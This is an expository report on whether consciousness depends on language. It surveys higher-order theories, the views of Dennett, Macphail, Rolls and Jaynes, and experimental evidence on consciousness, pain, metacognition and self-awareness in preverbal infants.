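# Whether consciousness depends on language: evidence from pronouns, infancy, life without speech, and aphasia

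## What it would mean for consciousness to depend on language

If consciousness depends on language, a creature without words or signs has no experiences, or at least no awareness of itself. A few philosophers and psychologists have defended some version of this view, often with animals in mind. It applies equally to human babies, deaf children who grow up with no sign language, and adults who lose language after a stroke.

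The claim that consciousness depends on language seems implausible for a baby in pain. When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel for a blood test, the baby screams and pulls the foot away, and few parents doubt that it hurts. The claim seems more plausible for a toddler who says "I fell", because the toddler has singled out one person among many, recalled something that happened to that person, and expressed it in a way someone else can understand. Pain does not seem to require any of that.

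People use the word "consciousness" both for what the baby has and for what the toddler has. In *What Is Dennett’s Theory a Theory of?*, the philosopher Ned Block calls it a "mongrel" notion for this reason, and complains that a thesis about consciousness can sound exciting because it seems to be about one thing but is true only of another. The terms therefore need to be defined first.

### Kinds of consciousness, and language

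Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A baby has it if a pinprick hurts. Minimal self-awareness is sensing one's body and actions as one's own, without thinking about oneself. A baby has this if its own kick feels different from a parent's tug on its leg. A self-concept is a representation of oneself that allows one to think about oneself as an object. A toddler who says "I fell" probably has one. Metacognition is monitoring or judging one's own mental states, such as knowing that one does not know where a ball went.

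In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, the philosopher David Rosenthal distinguishes being awake and responsive to sensory stimuli, as even insects can be, from being in a conscious mental state. A person who is awake can respond to something without experiencing it, and a person who is dreaming has experiences while asleep. We can therefore infer very little about whether a newborn is having conscious experiences from the fact that its eyes are open.

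In this report, language means a system of words or signs combined by grammar, whether spoken, signed or written. Speech is language produced with the voice. A deaf signer has language without it, and a child who never speaks may too. Communication also includes signals that are not language, such as a baby's cry or the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to food. Inner speech is talking silently to oneself. Some people who speak normally appear to have none, and *The interaction between language and consciousness*, by Aubinet, Gosseries and Majerus, notes that researchers have recently proposed the name "anendophasia" for this condition.

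### Three ways of depending

Constitutive dependence is the claim that nobody is conscious while they lack language. Developmental dependence is the claim that people need language to acquire consciousness, though perhaps not to keep it. A much weaker claim is that language shapes what people experience, but not whether they experience anything.

Each claim can be true of one kind of consciousness and false of another. For example, a toddler might need words to form a self-concept but not to feel pain. The evidence also bears differently on each claim.

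| Evidence | Constitutive dependence | Developmental dependence | Language shapes experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants who have no words yet | Can test it | Can test it | Little use alone |
| People who grow up without a language | Can test it | Can test it | Can test it, by comparison with language users |
| Adults with severe aphasia (loss of language through brain damage) | Can test it | Cannot test it, because they once had language | Can test it in part |
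| Children who understand language but never speak | Cannot test it, because they have language | Cannot test it, for the same reason | Can show only what speech adds |
| Experiments on how words affect perception | Cannot test it | Cannot test it | Can test it |

If constitutive dependence is true then so is developmental dependence, since anyone who became conscious before learning a language would be conscious without one. A single conscious infant who had not yet learned any language would therefore refute both. An adult who lost all language to aphasia but remained conscious would refute only constitutive dependence, because earlier years of using language may have produced a capacity for consciousness that remains after language is lost. The aphasia would have to be very severe, since many patients keep a good deal of language.

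Negative findings are weaker evidence here than positive ones. If newborns turned out to feel nothing, the cause might be an immature brain rather than a lack of words. Block similarly points out that teeth are a biological feature of people although they are not present at birth.

The evidence that language shapes experience is fairly good. Aubinet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lupyan and Ward, who showed a picture to one of people's eyes while flashing other images to the other, which keeps the picture out of awareness. People detected the hidden object faster and more accurately after a word that correctly named it, and more slowly and less accurately after a wrong word. In another experiment, Fugate and colleagues showed people a different emotional face in each eye, so that the two faces alternated in awareness. After reading an emotion word such as "angry", people saw the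 matching face for longer.

None of this shows that consciousness depends on language. Block draws an analogy with feet. People who have gone barefoot all their lives in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear high heels to work, but nobody infers that culture creates feet. Pain is a more direct example. When it fills the mind, Arbib (2016) remarks, the word "pain" is "inessential".

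### The argument from thoughts about one's own states

The main argument for real dependence runs as follows.

1. A mental state is conscious only if the person in that state has a thought about being in it.
2. Nobody can have thoughts about their own mental states without language.
3. So nobody can be in a conscious mental state without language.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. As written, its conclusion is constitutive dependence. Someone defending only developmental dependence can instead say that a child needs language to acquire the ability to have such thoughts.

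Perception without awareness provides most of the support for the idea that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own states. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes experiments in which a face appeared for 16 milliseconds and a second image followed immediately. People did not consciously see the face, yet they identified it more often than they would have by chance. In blindsight, a more dramatic case, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field. When pressed to guess about objects there, however, they are typically right more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Rosenthal's summary.

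According to higher-order theories of consciousness, these people lack any awareness of their own seeing. Rosenthal starts from the apparent truism that a state one is wholly unaware of is not conscious, and concludes that a state becomes conscious when one has the thought that one is in it. This higher-order thought is itself usually unconscious, which is why someone with a toothache does not notice a separate thought that they have one.

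The experiments are compatible with other answers. Unconscious perceptions are usually weaker than conscious ones, as Rosenthal points out when criticising other theories, so the difference could be signal strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Dretske, Tye and others hold that a state is conscious if it is poised to affect the creature's decisions. On that view, a baby's pain might be conscious even if the baby has no thought about it.

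Still, many philosophers accept the first premise. The second has less support, though José Luis Bermúdez argues for something close to it in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*. An animal can change its expectations when the evidence changes, as a dog does when it finds its bowl empty. But Bermúdez holds that only language users can revise their beliefs by thinking about thoughts, for example by considering whether they had good reason to expect a full bowl. Language plausibly matters for thoughts about beliefs, but the argument above also needs it to be necessary for thoughts about pains.

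Rosenthal thinks babies can have conscious sensations before they have any words. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother goes with the sound of her voice, and that surfaces with a certain look have a certain feel. No single sense can represent such a pairing, so he argues that the baby must represent it in a simple thought about its own sensations. On his view, babies therefore have higher-order thoughts about their sensations, which means those sensations can be conscious.

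On this account, children come to think consciously later, by learning to talk about their thoughts. Adults describe the child as thinking this or that, and the child learns to say "I think it's raining" when inclined to say "it's raining". Eventually the child becomes aware of the thought without noticing any inclination to speak. Rosenthal concludes that infants' thoughts, as opposed to their sensations, are probably not conscious.

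Rosenthal's argument is weakest in its claim that the baby's thought is about its sensations. A baby who hears a voice and expects a face may be representing only its mother. Rosenthal replies that the baby has no access to things in the world apart from the sensations they cause, but we can perceive things through sensations without thinking about those sensations. He does have other evidence that thoughts about one's own sensations do not need language, namely that great apes and some monkeys monitor and control their own cognitive processes.

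The second premise may also have the order backwards. In *Crossing the Rubicon*, the psychologist Michael Corballis (2020) cites the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that conversation already requires thoughts about thoughts. A speaker needs some idea of what the listener knows, and of what the listener takes the speaker to know. If Grice is right, some thinking about minds had to exist before language could begin. It would not follow that children think about their own minds before they have language, but it would mean that thoughts about mental states don't always require words.

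Many higher-order theorists therefore accept the first premise and reject the second. Some of them hardly need to address the question, because they think higher-order awareness is more like perceiving one's own states than thinking about them, and perceiving does not require sentences.

### Versions of the claim

Four writers are well known for tying consciousness to language. None of them defends quite the argument above, and the differences affect what would count against each view.

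Rolls comes nearest to claiming that consciousness depends on language. When a plan of the form "if A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C can do Z" fails, changing steps at random would be a slow way to repair it. A brain that can think about the plan may work out that B never did Y, and change that step. Rolls proposes that phenomenal consciousness is present when a brain does this kind of correcting, which requires higher-order thoughts with their own syntax. But by "language" he means any rule-governed manipulation of symbols, including a "mentalese" internal to the brain, which a deaf child with no sign language could have. He also denies that ordinary language is enough for consciousness, because a system could process sentences competently and feel nothing if it never had thoughts about its thoughts.

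Rolls says that correcting one's plans is the process that feels like something because it is very hard to conceive of it not feeling like anything. Even if one agrees, this is a reason to think that correcting one's plans is sufficient for experience, but not that it is necessary for experiences such as the pain of a newborn, who is not correcting a plan.

The psychologist Euan Macphail argues in *The Evolution of Consciousness* (1998) that consciousness depends on language. *The pleasure principle and beyond* (1999), Anthony Freeman's review of the book in Times Higher Education, sets out the argument. An actor can produce any pain behaviour without being in pain, so such behaviour does not prove that an animal or a baby feels anything. Feeling pain also has no obvious use, since a reflex would pull the limb away faster. Macphail then speculates "that a self is a prerequisite of any conscious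 experience", and that infants need language to form a self.

The fact that actors can scream without being in pain shows only that screaming is not the same thing as pain. Screaming may still be good evidence of pain, and an actor can also say "it hurts" without feeling any. Macphail's view is also hard to test because the language it requires is partly an innate competence of the kind Noam Chomsky described. An infant might have enough of this competence to form a self well before its first word, and so might a person raised without a language.

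In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Daniel Dennett (2005) says he believes that acquiring an actual spoken or signed language is necessary for there to be a subject, an "I" that it is like something to be. On his view, a newborn can be alert and respond to pain, but there is not yet anybody whose pain it is. He thinks that learning to talk lays down long-distance pathways in the brain, and that without them a nervous system lacks the unity of a single subject. He compares such a nervous system to two oxen yoked together, where there may be something it is like to be one ox but there is nothing it is like to be the pair.

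This is mainly a claim about development, but Dennett writes that the pathways must be "laid down and sustained" by activity tied to language, so it is unclear what he would expect of an adult who lost language. He is clearer about what would refute his hypothesis, such as finding that the unifying pathways already exist in normal infants or fetuses, or that a nervous system without language can review, rehearse and recollect events. He also does not want his hypothesis to weaken the moral protection given to babies.

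Dennett's view conflicts with the distinction between phenomenal consciousness and a self-concept, because he doubts that there can be experience without an organised subject to have it. Block thinks the consequences of any such view refute it. He argues that children learn their culture by seeing and hearing, so they cannot need that culture in order to see and hear. He also thinks we should not take seriously the question whether Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, first tasted or smelled anything when she began to learn language at seven. Dennett could answer that children might learn from sights and sounds that are not yet conscious, as people with blindsight respond to things they do not consciously see. Researchers can investigate the unity of the infant brain, and Block's incredulity does not settle it.

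The psychologist Julian Jaynes, who is often listed with the others, uses "consciousness" in a different sense. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, he means an inner "mind-space" in which an imagined "I" looks around, remembers and fits events into a story. He argues that people built this space out of metaphors. Somebody who solved a problem said "I see it", the word "see" brought in the idea of space, and repetition turned the figure of speech into a way of introspecting. Sensation, learning and even reasoning can go on without consciousness in this sense.

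Jaynes suggests that people spoke for thousands of years before they were conscious in this sense, and dates the change to between 1400 and 600 BC. He bases the date on his reading of the *Iliad* and other ancient texts, but the scarcity of introspection in an oral epic is weak evidence about the minds of the people who recited it. Even if his claim is true, it is about self-concepts and inner narration and does not cover the baby's pain.

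### Verbal report and what can replace it

These claims are hard to test because researchers usually establish that someone is conscious of something by asking them. Rolls names reportability as the main criterion for phenomenal consciousness in humans, and Rosenthal calls verbal report the "gold standard". A study that accepts only verbal reports will find no consciousness in people without language, whether or not they are conscious. Aubinet and colleagues describe this as a problem of circularity. It also affects tests that seem to require no talking. For example, researchers studying anaesthesia date the return of consciousness from a person's first response to a spoken command, which the person has to understand.

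Rosenthal distinguishes how we detect a conscious state from what makes it conscious. A report is good evidence because it expresses the speaker's awareness of being in that state. The awareness can exist without a report, and most conscious states go unreported. Other evidence could therefore also show that a state is conscious, if it were evidence of that awareness.

Behaviour alone may not show that perception is conscious. In the 1960s Lawrence Weiskrantz's laboratory removed the primary visual cortex of a macaque monkey called Helen, damage that abolishes conscious sight in humans. After a period of adjustment, Helen could walk round obstacles and catch flies in midair. Rosenthal takes this to show that elaborate, fluent behaviour can come from perception that is not conscious.

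Rosenthal thinks an experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig does better. They tested three macaques that had lost only the left primary visual cortex and so had blindsight in the right half of the visual field. The monkeys learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant nothing had appeared. For stimuli in the right half, they chose "nothing" whenever they could, and when they could not, they often touched the correct place. For stimuli in the left half, they never chose "nothing", and Rosenthal infers that they consciously saw those stimuli. The inference assumes that the "nothing" spot meant to a monkey roughly what "I see nothing" means to a patient, but the method does distinguish two kinds of seeing without requiring the subject to speak.

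To judge whether infants are conscious, the philosopher Henry Taylor, writing in Daily Maverick (2024), recommends looking for several markers at once, an approach he developed with the psychologist Andy Bremner. The markers include paying attention, remembering an adult's action and imitating it later, and patterns of brain activity that in adults accompany conscious but not subliminal perception. Any one of these might occur without experience, but finding several together would justify more confidence that an infant is conscious.

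The brain patterns need careful interpretation, because adults in such experiments are usually reporting what they see. Aubinet and colleagues describe a study by Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues that compared people who had to report what they saw with people who did not. Activity towards the back of the brain was much the same in both conditions, but significant frontal activity appeared only when people reported. Treating frontal activity as the mark of consciousness would therefore mean unknowingly relying on report again. Bayne and colleagues propose to validate new tests first on otherwise healthy adults in unresponsive states, and then to extend them gradually to harder cases. Those adults can at least say afterwards what they experienced, whereas a baby cannot, and a baby's brain differs from an adult's in many ways besides the lack of language.

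## Whether infants have experiences before they have words

Babies cannot report their experiences, so researchers study how early in life infants show the brain responses and behaviour that accompany conscious perception in adults.

*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) describes two views of when consciousness begins and argues for an early date. On the early-onset view, consciousness is probably present at birth or shortly after, and may begin in the last third of pregnancy. On the late-onset view, it requires cognitive capacities that children are unlikely to have until they are at least a year old.

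On the late-onset view, experience begins at the earliest around the age when most children say their first words. Evidence that it begins earlier would refute both constitutive and developmental dependence of phenomenal consciousness on language. If it does begin that late, the role of words would remain an open question.

Only a minority of specialists now think that consciousness begins late. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 attendees of two conferences in 2025. Of these, 75 per cent said newborns are typically conscious and 9 per cent said they are not. Only 6 per cent thought consciousness begins at six months or later, but 49 per cent thought this of self-consciousness. The respondents volunteered, and 94 were at a conference on infant consciousness, so they may not be typical even of the field.

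### What theories of consciousness predict

On higher-order theories, when consciousness begins depends on what kind of awareness of one's own states it requires. If that awareness has to be a thought that uses concepts such as "seeing" or "pain", consciousness probably starts late, since there is little sign that newborns have such concepts. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts this consequence. *Are Infants Conscious?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2023) describes his explanation of why our intuition disagrees. When we imagine ourselves in the baby's place, the pain we imagine is conscious, so we suppose that the baby's is too. This might explain why people believe infants feel pain whether or not they do, but it is not evidence that infants feel none.

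Other higher-order theorists set weaker requirements for consciousness, which allows it to begin earlier. Rocco Gennaro argues that infants have simple, partly innate concepts of mental states within the first year. Uriah Kriegel holds that an experience can represent itself without using any concepts. Bayne and colleagues note that some recent versions require only that the brain have a model of how reliable its own perceptual signals are, and a baby might have such a model long before it can think about seeing.

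In global workspace theory, a sight or sound becomes conscious when the brain makes information about it available to many systems at once, including those for memory, attention and action. Newborns seem to have some kind of workspace involving frontal and parietal brain areas, but supporters of the theory have not specified how widely a workspace must share information to count as global. For this reason, Bayne and colleagues do not give a definite date for when consciousness begins under the theory, whereas Passos-Ferreira's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the theory as early-onset.

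Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the information in a whole system beyond the information in its parts. Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a brain, but researchers have measured an approximation of it, and their results imply consciousness near birth. This is weak support for early onset unless one already accepts the theory, because a theory on which even a thermostat can be slightly conscious was unlikely to exclude newborns.

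Local re-entry theory, also called recurrent processing theory, gives the most specific reason to think that consciousness begins later in infancy. According to this theory, a person sees something consciously only when signals travel back from higher to lower areas of the visual cortex. The anatomy of the infant brain suggests that these feedback loops are immature for the first six or seven months.

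Experiments on masking support the same conclusion. Adults often fail to see an object if an outline or four dots appear around its position just after it is shown. The usual explanation is that the second image disrupts feedback. Nakashima and colleagues found that infants under seven months still perceive the object. If this is because they have no feedback to disrupt, the theory implies that they have no visual experience, even though they detect an object that adults miss.

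In *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024), Passos-Ferreira offers two other readings. The theory could be wrong, and vision without feedback could be conscious. Or young infants could have the early feedback within visual areas that experience requires, and lack only the later feedback from frontal and parietal areas, which masks disrupt. She admits that the second reading is somewhat speculative. The masking experiments also test only vision, and a baby with no visual experience might still hear, smell and feel pain.

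None of these theories makes language a condition of experience. Where they imply that experience begins late, the reason is that young infants lack concepts of mental states or feedback within the visual cortex. Language could matter if children need words to acquire those concepts, but it is hard to see how learning words would supply the feedback.

The theories do agree on the importance of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes on sensory signals. These connections form at about 24 to 26 weeks of gestation, and many researchers think consciousness cannot begin earlier. Some researchers put more weight on the brainstem. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues that consciousness begins gradually, most likely starting in the third trimester. It argues against the paediatrician Hugo Lagercrantz's view that a surge of noradrenaline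 at birth wakes the brain.

### Looking for several markers at once

Because the theories disagree, Bayne and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on any of them. Like Henry Taylor, they look for several markers together. They take markers that track consciousness in adults, find the age at which each first appears in infants, and check whether those ages are close together.

A marker of consciousness has high specificity if unconscious people rarely show it, and high sensitivity if conscious people almost always do. Verbal report has poor sensitivity because many conscious people cannot speak, so we can't tell from a baby's silence whether the baby is conscious. Bayne and colleagues look for markers with high specificity, whatever their sensitivity. With such markers, researchers can show that consciousness has begun by a certain age, but not that it was absent before.

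They also prefer brain responses to behaviour, because young babies have little control over their movements and may well be conscious before they can do anything to show it. Psychologists have also repeatedly lowered their estimates of when infants acquire various abilities after inventing more sensitive tasks.

Agreement among the markers is persuasive only to the extent that they could be wrong independently. If they all depended on the same long-range connections in the brain, they would appear together as those connections matured, whether or not experience appeared too. Using different techniques helps with measurement errors but does not remove this problem.

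In their review *Markers of consciousness in infants*, Frohlich and Bayne (2024) discuss four kinds of marker and conclude that infants are likely to be conscious by five months, if not earlier.

#### Brain networks

In adults, a set of brain regions called the default mode network is active when the mind wanders. Other networks, in the frontal and parietal areas, are active when people attend to the world. When activity in the default mode network rises, activity in these other networks tends to fall, and vice versa. This alternation breaks down under anaesthesia and after severe brain damage, and returns when patients recover consciousness.

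Early studies found only a rudimentary default mode network in infants. In *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness in full-term and preterm infants*, Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022) later examined scans of nearly 300 full-term newborns and of 73 premature babies who had reached their due dates. They found distinct networks in both groups, and a reciprocal relationship between the default mode network and one of the attention networks. Passos-Ferreira adds that the relationship is weaker than in adults and the networks less well organised.

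These scans are stronger evidence about whether babies can have experiences than about whether they were having any when scanned. Researchers usually scan sleeping babies, because the scanner is loud and awake babies move. Adults can also be conscious without activity in the default mode network, and connections within it can sometimes persist without consciousness. Still, the result removes one argument that consciousness begins late, namely that newborn brains lack these networks altogether.

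#### Attention

A sudden movement can draw someone's attention without their being aware of it, as happens in some people with blindsight. Newborns' turning towards a bright object is therefore weak evidence that they are aware of it. At about four months, infants begin to direct their own attention. They can learn not to look at a cue on one side if an attractive display regularly follows it somewhere else.

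The attentional blink is more closely connected with awareness. When two pictures appear in quick succession, people often miss the second because they are still occupied with the first. In adults this happens only if they consciously perceived the first. Hochmann and Kouider measured where infants looked when faces appeared one after another, and found a blink in five-month-olds. It lasted about 1,200 milliseconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in adults and three-year-olds on the same task.

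If infants are conscious, they may take in the world much more slowly than we do. Their attentional blink may also be a bottleneck in unconscious processing. Passos-Ferreira reports doubts about whether a true attentional blink occurs before six months, though Leroy and colleagues found a related effect at three months, using a teddy bear followed by a face.

#### Combining sight and sound

In the McGurk effect, people watch a speaker's lips form "ga" while they hear a recording of "ba", and they seem to hear "da". The effect disappears in adults when experimenters use flashing images to keep them from consciously seeing the lips. Combining the sight and sound therefore apparently requires awareness in this case, although simple combinations of sight and sound can occur unconsciously.

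Burnham and Dodd found the McGurk effect in five-month-olds, and other researchers have found it less consistently in four-month-olds. The effect involves speech sounds, so infants might need to have heard people talk before they show it, but they do not need to know what any word means.

#### Violated sound patterns

The best evidence for consciousness soon after birth comes from listening experiments. For example, a baby hears many groups of four low tones followed by a high one. The high tone breaks the local pattern within each group, but the baby can learn the global pattern that every group ends with a high tone. The experimenter then plays five low tones. Nothing changes within this group, so it is surprising only to someone who has kept track of the earlier groups.

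Adults' brains respond to both violations with an electrical wave called the P300, which begins about 300 milliseconds after the sound. An unconscious person's brain can still respond to local violations but generally does not respond to global ones. Researchers have not found the response to global violations in comatose patients or in adults who are asleep or not paying attention.

Basirat and colleagues found a similar response to global violations in three-month-olds, between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds after the sound. Moser and colleagues, using magnetic recordings of brain activity, found one in awake newborns in their first week. They later reported a response in fetuses from 35 weeks of gestation. But the fetuses did not respond to local violations, and the neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz suggests that they may have heard each group as a single sound. The "global" violation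 would then have been an ordinary change from one sound to another, which even an unconscious brain can detect.

| Marker | Earliest age | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal activity between brain networks | Birth | It shows a capacity, and is not always linked to consciousness |
| Response to violated global sound patterns | First week of life | Few experiments, and a slower response than in adults |
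| Attention directed by the infant | About 4 months | Its link with consciousness is disputed |
| McGurk effect | 5 months, less consistently at 4 | Validated only in adults |
| Attentional blink | 5 months, with a related effect at 3 | It may be a limit on unconscious processing |

Two of the markers of consciousness appear around birth, and the others appear between three and five months. These ages are consistent with consciousness beginning at birth, because a conscious newborn might be too immature to show the later markers. They are equally consistent with consciousness beginning at four months, if the two early markers are unreliable in newborns. The evidence that infants are conscious by five months is therefore better than the evidence that they are conscious at birth.

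Evidence from the complexity of brain activity is mixed. In adults, the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse distinguishes conscious from unconscious states very accurately. Applying such pulses to babies would be unethical, so researchers are developing a version that uses sounds or other stimuli. Around the time of birth, the complexity of spontaneous brain activity increases, as one might expect if consciousness were emerging, but the complexity of responses to sound decreases. Frohlich and Bayne say they cannot yet explain the discrepancy.

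### Faces at the threshold of visibility

The best-known search for a marker of conscious vision in infants is *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013), by Sid Kouider and colleagues. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months while showing them faces for varying lengths of time. Other images shown before and after the faces made the briefest ones hard to see.

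When adults are shown a face for varying lengths of time, a late brain response appears at roughly the duration at which they begin to say they saw the face. The response is weak or absent below that duration and pronounced above it. This makes it a better candidate for a marker of consciousness than a response that strengthens gradually the longer the face is shown.

All three groups of infants had a late response with this threshold pattern. It was weak in the five-month-olds and began at about 900 milliseconds. In the older infants it lasted longer and began at about 750 milliseconds, more than twice as late as in adults. Kouider and colleagues concluded that the mechanism behind the threshold for conscious perception already exists in infancy and speeds up as the child grows.

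In adults, the link between the late response and awareness rests on people's reports of what they saw, which infants can't give. Bower reported at the time, in *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains*, that some researchers doubted whether the response reflected experience at all. It might reflect what the brain does after a conscious perception, such as storing it in memory, in which case a baby could see a face without showing the late response. Or processing in an immature brain might become more intense at some threshold, without the baby having any experience below or above it.

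Kouider's result is also in some tension with the finding that masks made of four dots around an object have no effect before six or seven months. Kouider's masks may have worked differently, for example by obscuring the face itself, but a threshold at five months still may not mean what it means in an adult.

The experiment included no infants younger than five months. In *Perceptual awareness in human infants* (2024), Dehaene-Lambertz, who worked on the experiment, concludes from such brain responses that infants perceive consciously in the second half of their first year. She considers the evidence before five months less solid, mainly because there are so few studies.

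### Pain in newborns

As recently as the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on babies without anaesthetic because they assumed babies' nervous systems were too immature for conscious pain. Most researchers now think newborns feel pain, but this is hard to show because the nervous system can detect a harmful stimulus and trigger a response without any unpleasant experience. This detection is called nociception. Frohlich and Bayne leave pain out of their cluster of markers of consciousness because they know of no well-confirmed way to distinguish pain from nociception in a young infant.

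Babies cry, grimace and pull away from a pinprick, but each of these could be a reflex. Passos-Ferreira points out that a light touch can trigger the same withdrawal in a newborn, and that babies with brain damage may grimace when nothing is hurting them. The cortex can also respond to a painful stimulus even when the baby's face does not change. For these reasons, researchers turned to brain imaging.

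In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (2015), Goksan, Hartley and colleagues pressed a retracting rod against the skin of newborns and adults during brain scans. Of the 20 brain regions active in adults, 18 were active in newborns. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are involved in emotion and motivation. The newborns' brains also responded to a force of 128 millinewtons much as adults' brains did to 512 millinewtons, which suggests that babies are more sensitive to pain, if they feel it.

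Critics reply that it is a mistake to infer pain from activity in these regions, since most of them also respond to a loud noise or anything else striking. A later study, *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis of neonates’ noxious-stimulus evoked brain activity*, partly answers them by comparing newborns' responses with several maps of adult brain activity. The responses matched a map compiled from research on pain and another that predicts how intense adults say their pain is. They did not match the maps for "salience", "attention" or "arousal", which one would expect them to match if the babies were merely startled.

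They did not match the map for "unpleasant" either. This result and the two inactive regions in the earlier experiment raise the possibility that newborns sense something like pain but mind it less than we do. I don't put much weight on that, because the "unpleasant" map probably reflects adult reactions to many things besides pain. In their commentary on the earlier study, *How do babies feel pain?*, Ranger and Grunau (2015) say only that newborns seem to experience "some aspects" of pain as adults do.

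Passos-Ferreira answers the reflex objection partly by appealing to flexible behaviour, which the philosopher Michael Tye treats as a sign of consciousness. Newborns adjust their behaviour to circumstances. If the milk is too hot, for example, they suck irregularly and may then refuse to suck at all. But flexible behaviour does not prove consciousness if, as Rosenthal thinks, the monkey Helen found her way around without conscious sight.

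Her better reply is that pain explains the whole pattern. The baby pulls away, cries and shows cortical activity that rises with the strength of the reflex. In adults, this combination usually accompanies pain. Anyone who thinks the baby feels nothing has to explain why it would have a different cause in the first week of life. The brain's immaturity might explain the difference, but the imaging has made that explanation less plausible.

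### Infants who monitor their own uncertainty

If consciousness requires awareness of one's own mental states, it matters whether infants can have such awareness without words. Experiments by Goupil and Kouider suggest that they have at least a simple form of it. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016) reports that infants of 12 and 18 months persisted longer with a choice when it was correct than when it was wrong. When they made a mistake, their brains also produced a signal that occurs in adults when they detect their own errors.

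In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (2016), Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider then tested whether infants can act on their uncertainty. Twenty-month-olds watched an experimenter hide a toy and later had to point to where it was. Some could ask for help without speaking, while a control group had to decide alone. The infants who could ask did so more often when the choice was difficult, and they made fewer errors than the control group.

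This is metacognition, since the infants were monitoring how well they remembered. It counts against the claim that people need language to monitor their own memory. The younger infants in the first experiment are a better test of that claim than the children in the second, because most children of twenty months know quite a few words.

A sceptic can also say that the infants were not thinking about their memories. A weak memory might make a child hesitate, and the child might learn to look to a parent when it hesitates. This behaviour would not satisfy a higher-order theorist who requires a thought such as "I don't remember where it is", but it might well satisfy one who requires only that the brain track the reliability of its own signals. So the experiments support the versions of the theory that allow early consciousness, but they do not show that any of them is correct.

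### Immature brains and lost memories

The most general objection to this research is that researchers validated their markers of consciousness in adults. Adults may need consciousness to track a global sound pattern, while infants' brains track it unconsciously. Passos-Ferreira replies that nobody has observed unconscious detection of global violations elsewhere. That reply is reasonable, but the evidence behind it comes mostly from adults, whom the sceptic considers a poor guide to infants.

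A better answer is that the sceptic has to apply the objection to each marker separately, and suppose that infants combine lip movements and voices unconsciously, that their attentional blink is unconscious, and that their late response to faces is too, although in adults all three involve awareness. This is possible, particularly if one kind of immaturity explains all three. But the sceptic needs a reason to think that the missing part of the brain is the part that matters for experience, and theories of consciousness disagree about which part that is.

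Adults remember nothing of their infancy, but this does not show that infants have no experiences, because experiences can be forgotten. People forget most of their dreams, and adults with severe damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for remembering events, can describe what is in front of them and have no memory of it an hour later.

Infants may store memories that adults cannot retrieve. In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, Tristan Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 awake infants, aged about four months to two years, while they looked at photographs. The researchers later showed each photograph beside a new one and treated longer looking at the old one as a sign of memory. In infants older than about one year, the hippocampus had been more active when they first saw the photographs they later seemed to remember. This suggests that older infants record individual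 events and that much of the forgetting happens afterwards.

Storing a photograph in memory does not prove that the infant saw it consciously, and the study does not show how much infants store at earlier ages. The result is more directly relevant to Dennett's hypothesis, which would be false if events could be recollected without language. Looking longer at a familiar photograph is far from recollection, but it shows that children have one of the abilities that recollection requires when they have only just begun to speak.

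## How infants perceive themselves and come to recognise themselves

An infant could feel pain and see faces without being aware of itself, so being conscious by five months would not show when infants become aware of themselves or whether they need words to do so. From birth, infants respond differently to their own bodies than to other things, which suggests that minimal self-awareness begins without language. Clear signs of a self-concept appear at around 18 months, when most children already know some words, so it is harder to determine what role language plays in it.

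The philosopher Julian Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, illustrates a similar distinction with animals that find their way home. A desert ant keeps track of its nest as, say, 200 steps away in a certain direction. The distance is measured from the ant, but nothing in the ant's brain needs to stand for the ant. Fruit bats seem to use something more like a map. When researchers released bats in a distant crater where they could not perceive any familiar landmarks, the bats flew about at random until they got out, and then headed home. To use such a map, a bat has to represent its own position as well as its cave's. An infant might sense its own body roughly as the ant senses the direction of its nest, and act on that information without representing itself as one thing among others.

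The psychologist Philippe Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, uses children's reactions to a mirror to describe how self-awareness develops. At level 0, a creature mistakes the reflection for part of the world, like a bird that flies into the glass. At level 1, it registers that the movements it sees match those it feels, and at level 2 it explores this match. At level 3, a child recognises that the reflection is "me". At level 4, the child also recognises itself in old photographs, and at level 5 it thinks about how it looks to other people. Rochat places level 1 at birth and level 2 at about two months, and thinks children reach level 5 by age four or five. Levels 1 and 2 require only minimal self-awareness, whereas the higher levels require a self-concept.

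### How infants perceive their own bodies

When something touches a newborn's cheek, the baby tends to turn its head towards it, as if to feed. Rochat and Susan Hespos compared how 24-hour-old babies reacted when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek and when their own hand happened to touch it. The babies turned significantly more to the finger. A baby feels its own touch in both the hand and the cheek, but feels someone else's only in the cheek. Rochat thinks newborns use differences like this to distinguish their bodies from everything else.

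The experiment is good evidence against the traditional view that newborns cannot tell themselves from their surroundings. It is weaker evidence that a newborn feels its hand to be its own. Adults' nervous systems dampen the sensations that their own movements cause, which is why people can hardly tickle themselves. This dampening requires no thought about whose hand it is. A newborn's nervous system might do something similar whether or not the baby feels anything.

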